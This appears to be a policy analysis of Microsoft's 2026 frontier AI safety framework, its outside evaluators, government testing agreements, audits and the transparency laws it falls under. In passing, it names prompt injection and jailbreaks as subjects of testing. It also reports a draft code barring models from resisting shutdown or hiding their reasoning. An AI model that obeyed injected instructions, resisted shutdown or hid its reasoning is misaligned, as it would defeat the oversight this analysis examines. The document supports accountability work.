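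California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB-53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. The report must list the languages the model supports and the forms its output takes, two of the fields left empty in the MAI-Thinking-1 card. Companies may remove trade secrets and dangerous details, but the law, unlike the Seoul commitments, requires them to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can.

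MAI-Thinking-1 is far too small to require a release report under this law. If Microsoft has not started training a much larger model, these duties may not yet apply to the company.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its publication requirements largely follow California's law, but the act gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, while California normally allows 15 days.

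The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. They require companies to publish a summary of each model's training data. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to comply with the wider rules. Its safety chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, asks companies to send the EU's AI Office a framework and a detailed safety report on each model. They have to publish summaries of these documents only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Microsoft could therefore comply in full without telling the public anything about a model's risk level.

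Most of what Microsoft has visibly posted under these and related laws covers training data and basic facts. Microsoft writes in the 2026 Transparency Report that it was among the first companies to publish a data summary and model card under the EU code, which it did for MAI-Image-1. It also posted data summaries for that model and for Phi-4-Reasoning ahead of AB 2013, a separate California law on training data. Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) gives 2 June 2026 as the date that model entered the EU market and lists MAI-Thinking-1, on which it depends, as "coming soon to the EU". These documents help copyright holders and customers, but a summary of training data doesn't show whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

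The revised framework is the only public document that clearly fits the three new rules on severe risk, and its change log refers to all of them. The report's chapters on development and release mention no model-specific safety report under any of these rules. Microsoft may have sent reports to regulators, but the EU's AI Office does not normally publish those it receives, and California keeps incident reports confidential.

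### Publishing changes to the framework

These laws probably also explain Microsoft's new rule on revisions. The 2025 wording, "where appropriate", allowed Microsoft to publish an update late or not at all. Microsoft now promises to publish material revisions within 30 days of adopting them, the same limit California sets.

The new rule is better because Microsoft can no longer keep a material change private. But it lets the company work under changed rules for up to a month before anyone outside knows about them, and in that time Microsoft could release a model that the old rules would have held back. Microsoft also decides which changes are material. It did not list the dropped definition of frontier capabilities separately, which suggests that its threshold may be fairly high.

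California also requires companies to publish their reasons for a material change, as the Seoul preamble does. Microsoft does not promise this in its rule, although its change log gives brief reasons for most of the 2026 changes. The log dates each version only by month and does not give separate dates for adoption and publication, so readers cannot check whether Microsoft meets its own 30-day limit.

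## What outside evaluators do and what Microsoft says about them

Microsoft tells the public a fair amount about the outsiders who test its AI, much less about those who advised on its safety framework, and nothing about anyone outside the company who checks that staff follow the framework. Commitment VIII covers all three, but companies agreed only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part.

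### Outside experts in the framework

In the 2025 version, Microsoft wrote one sentence about outside evaluation, saying that evaluations would involve qualified external experts "as appropriate", provided they met its security standards. Microsoft did not specify who would judge what was appropriate, what the experts could do with a model, or whether the public would hear about it.

The 2026 version partly fills these gaps. Microsoft now writes that it engages qualified third parties in ways that suit a model's risk profile. They may get API access to run their own tests on the model, or they may review tests that Microsoft's staff have already run. Internal experts who are independent of the development team decide whether to involve third parties. Microsoft discloses how and to what extent third parties took part "where applicable".

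This is an improvement, because a team trying to release a model on time has little reason to invite a critic, and the new rule takes that choice away from it. But the people who now choose still work for Microsoft, and outsiders have no right to insist on a test.

Someone who reviews Microsoft's records can point out a missing test but cannot find out what it would have shown. A tester with API access can run the missing test, but may not be able to test as deeply as Microsoft's staff, who can fine-tune a model to bring out a dangerous ability. Safeguards could also block the answers that an outside tester needs to see, and Microsoft doesn't promise testers a version without them.

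The clause on third parties applies only to the deeper capability assessment. If a model shows no frontier capabilities in the first screening, Microsoft can release it without any outside test for severe risks. Microsoft mentions no third parties in the later tests, when staff decide whether safeguards have made a high-risk model safe enough to release.

"Where applicable" is the weakest part of the new wording. It may limit the promise to cases where a law such as California's requires disclosure, in which case the promise adds nothing to the law and is narrower than Commitment VIII, which has no such limit.

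### The agreements with the US and UK governments

The most promising outside testers are two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Microsoft announced agreements with both on 5 May 2026. According to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, the agreements include work to test its frontier models, assess safeguards and reduce risks to national security and public safety.

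In the United States, Microsoft has a memorandum of understanding with CAISI and a research agreement with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI. The partners plan to develop more systematic ways of attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, along with shared datasets and procedures that other testers can repeat. In its 2026 Transparency Report, Microsoft says they will test for problems such as jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads.

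The British agreement covers methods for testing dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. It also includes research on the security and reliability of AI agents and on how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations.

Much of this is research into how to test. It should improve future tests, but it doesn't show whether a particular Microsoft model is safe. Microsoft describes the testing itself only in general terms. It writes that government evaluators "can help examine" how its models respond to misuse and to attempts to bypass safeguards, but it does not promise to submit any particular model.

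In the announcement and the report's account of the agreements, Microsoft also doesn't specify whether the institutes will test a model before release, how long they would have, or whether a bad result could delay a launch. Tests after release are still useful because Microsoft can tighten safeguards or withdraw a model that it hosts, but users will already have had access to it.

Who may publish the results is also unclear. Microsoft promises to "share what we learn", which leaves the company to choose what it shares. A bad result could stay private unless the institutes can publish without Microsoft's consent, which would make the agreements stronger than they look. The text of the two agreements might settle this, but the announcement does not include it.

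The Transparency Report came out four months after the agreements, but its passages on the agreements contain no test results for any Microsoft model. MAI-Thinking-1 was an obvious candidate for testing because its wider release came in August, yet the report's paragraph on that model mentions no outside evaluator. The institutes may have tested it privately, or they may not have tested it because it was not at the frontier.

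Microsoft justifies the agreements by writing that testing for national security risks "necessarily must be a collaborative endeavor with governments", because institutions like CAISI and AISI have expertise that nobody else has. If so, Microsoft cannot show on its own that a frontier model is safe to release, and it should make a firmer promise to have governments test each one before release. The framework, which is three months older than the agreements, contains no such commitment.

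### Firms, universities and clinicians

Microsoft also uses private testers. It reports that over the past year it worked with ten firms that specialise in general AI risks and red-teaming, and with eight other firms and government institutes on severe risks, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The eight may include CAISI and AISI.

Their work is the best evidence that Microsoft uses outsiders to assess the kind of risk the Seoul commitments address. But the company doesn't name the firms, list the models they tested or summarise what they found. Even if the tests have to stay confidential, Microsoft could name the models. Readers cannot tell whether these experts examined a new model before release or a finished product such as Copilot.

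Much of the other outside work in the report is product testing or general research:

| Outsiders | Subject of their work | Tests of Microsoft models for severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI and AISI | Dangerous capabilities, safeguards and test methods | Covered by the agreements, but no results in the report |
| Eight firms and government institutes | Biological, chemical, cyber and other severe risks | Probably, but models and results not given |
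| Ten firms | General AI risks and red-teaming | Unclear |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | Overreliance and emotional dependence on chatbots | None described |
| Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority | Security of AI agents, safety in Southeast Asian languages, trusted access to frontier models | None described |
| External Red Team Alliance, 18 university labs | AI safety and security research | None described, though members may join red-teaming later |
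| More than 250 clinicians | Clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety of Copilot Health | No |

Despite its name, the External Red Team Alliance is for now mainly a research grant. Microsoft launched it in 2026 to give unrestricted funding to labs on six continents. This is a good way to support independent research, since the labs can pursue questions that Microsoft might not have chosen. But Microsoft says it is still developing the labs' role in its own red-teaming, and for now the alliance gives it little to report about the risks of a particular model.

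Microsoft discloses more about the outside evaluation of Copilot Health, which answers users' health questions and can draw on their medical records, than about its outside experts on weapons. Clinicians from over two dozen countries judged the product alongside members of the public. Microsoft discloses which product they examined, roughly how many took part and what they looked for, but not their scores or whether it paid them.

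External researchers have also found problems without being invited to look, including the flaw in Copilot's audit records. That flaw was an ordinary security problem, not a frontier risk, but it shows why a company with its own large testing programme still benefits from outsiders who look for different things.

### Who advised on the framework

In both versions of the framework, Microsoft says "both internal and external experts" advised on its list of tracked capabilities. It added two capabilities in 2026 but left that sentence unchanged, so readers can't tell whether outside experts advised on the additions.

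In the 2026 version, Microsoft adds that external experts informed its risk models, which describe who might misuse an AI model, how, and what technical obstacles they would face. Staff use the risk models to choose which scenarios to test and which to rule out early, so a mistake could keep a real threat from being tested. Outside advice is valuable at this stage, particularly from people who know how weapons programmes work.

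Microsoft doesn't disclose who these experts were, how many it consulted, what they recommended or whether it took their advice. It also doesn't mention any outside advice on the thresholds between risk levels, though commitment II calls for such input and reviewers have criticised the thresholds as vague.

The Transparency Report adds only that the 2026 revision reflects feedback from "internal and external stakeholders". Microsoft names its partners on less sensitive subjects. It held workshops on AI memory with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil society group, and worked with the consultancy Ethical Resolve to gather experts' views on its company-wide Responsible AI Standard. Some weapons experts may need to stay anonymous, but Microsoft could still give their fields or the type of institution they work for.

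Microsoft links only one organisation to the subject of thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Microsoft and other leading AI developers. Microsoft writes that it contributes to and learns from the forum's reports, including one on risk categories and thresholds. The forum's members also develop common testing methods, share information about risks under an agreement announced in 2025, and fund laboratory experiments on biological threats.

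But the forum is not an independent reviewer, because its members are the companies whose frameworks need reviewing. They have a common interest in standards they can all meet. If they settled on a weak threshold, each could cite the forum's report as best practice. Microsoft does not claim that the forum has reviewed or approved its framework.

Microsoft measures the security of unreleased model weights against security levels developed by RAND, a research organisation outside the industry. This gives outsiders a standard to compare Microsoft with, but Microsoft does the measuring itself.

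Stelling and colleagues scored the 2025 version of Microsoft's framework, and The Midas Project covered Microsoft in its Seoul Tracker. Both reviews were independent and relied on public evidence. Microsoft mentions neither in the 2026 version of the framework.

### Who checks that staff follow the framework

The framework mentions only internal audit and board oversight. Microsoft calls the audit "independent", but for internal auditors that normally means independence from the staff they examine, not from the company. Microsoft could satisfy commitment VIII on this point by stating that no outsider audits its adherence. It has not done so, and readers have to infer this from the absence of any named auditor.

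The closest thing to an external audit is certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Outside auditors grant it, and Microsoft lists nine certified products and services, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot and Copilot Health.

An audit of this kind can reveal missing records or unclear responsibilities. But the standard covers the management system, so a certificate doesn't show that a model's risk is low. The list includes none of the models Microsoft AI develops, and Microsoft does not say that the auditors looked at the Frontier Governance Framework.

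Microsoft also helped found the Appia Foundation, in which companies are developing common specifications for assessing AI systems. These could eventually give auditors clearer criteria. Even without them, an outside auditor could already audit the framework by comparing the dates of assessments with release dates and checking that the responsible executives received the results.

### What Microsoft's leaders asked for in autumn 2026

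In September and October, senior Microsoft executives called for more outside scrutiny than the company's own rules require. Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, told Herrera (2026, *Microsoft AI chief*) that it was time for AI companies to coordinate on safety. He said that in practice this "means disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties".

Two days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had gone further by committing to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company. They would verify Anthropic's safety practices and report incidents. Suleyman replied that companies had discussed such evaluators for years but still had to find a neutral third party, define the work, set a start date and settle the details with regulators.

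These difficulties are real, but some look smaller for Microsoft than Suleyman suggested. The company already has agreements with two government institutes that could act as the third party or help choose one. Microsoft could also start with one model and a limited set of records.

The two proposals would also reveal different things. Disclosing a model's capabilities helps outsiders judge its risks, which is the first subject of commitment VIII. Evaluators inside the company could also check whether staff follow their own rules, and Microsoft has no arrangement for outsiders to check this. Suleyman declined to say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact that OpenAI's chief executive had said was coming.

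In November, after Suleyman set out his principle, Microsoft announced its cybersecurity model MAI Cyber 2 Flash without publishing a risk level for it. Microsoft may have told a government institute more in private, which would fit that principle.

Also in September, Microsoft opened a public consultation on a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the draft bars Microsoft's in-house models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the draft is 37 pages long and that Microsoft intends it to guide model development from 2027.

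The consultation gives the public a say in how Microsoft's models should behave, and commitment VIII lists the public among the outsiders who might take part. But people who comment on a draft cannot test a model or inspect the company's records. The consultation also concerns a document separate from the framework, so it doesn't cover whether Microsoft's risk thresholds are in the right place.

In October, Brad Smith told the BBC that washing machines face more safety rules than AI (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft's Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*). His proposals included an emergency brake for AI systems and incident reports (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*). Incident reports would give outsiders valuable evidence, but only after something had gone wrong.

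Mills (2026), in *AI Needs Safety Laws Like Washing Machines, Brad Smith*, reports that Smith also wanted independent, government-led evaluation of AI products before they go on sale. If Mills reports this correctly, it is the proposal closest to commitment VIII and goes well beyond the framework. A law would have clear advantages over a voluntary promise, since it would also apply to Microsoft's competitors and Microsoft could not drop it in a later revision. But Microsoft can accept such tests before a law requires them.

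None of these statements obliges Microsoft to accept outside checks. The third-party clause in its framework comes closer, because California could enforce it if SB-53 applies to Microsoft. But the words "appropriate" and "where applicable" would leave a regulator little to enforce.
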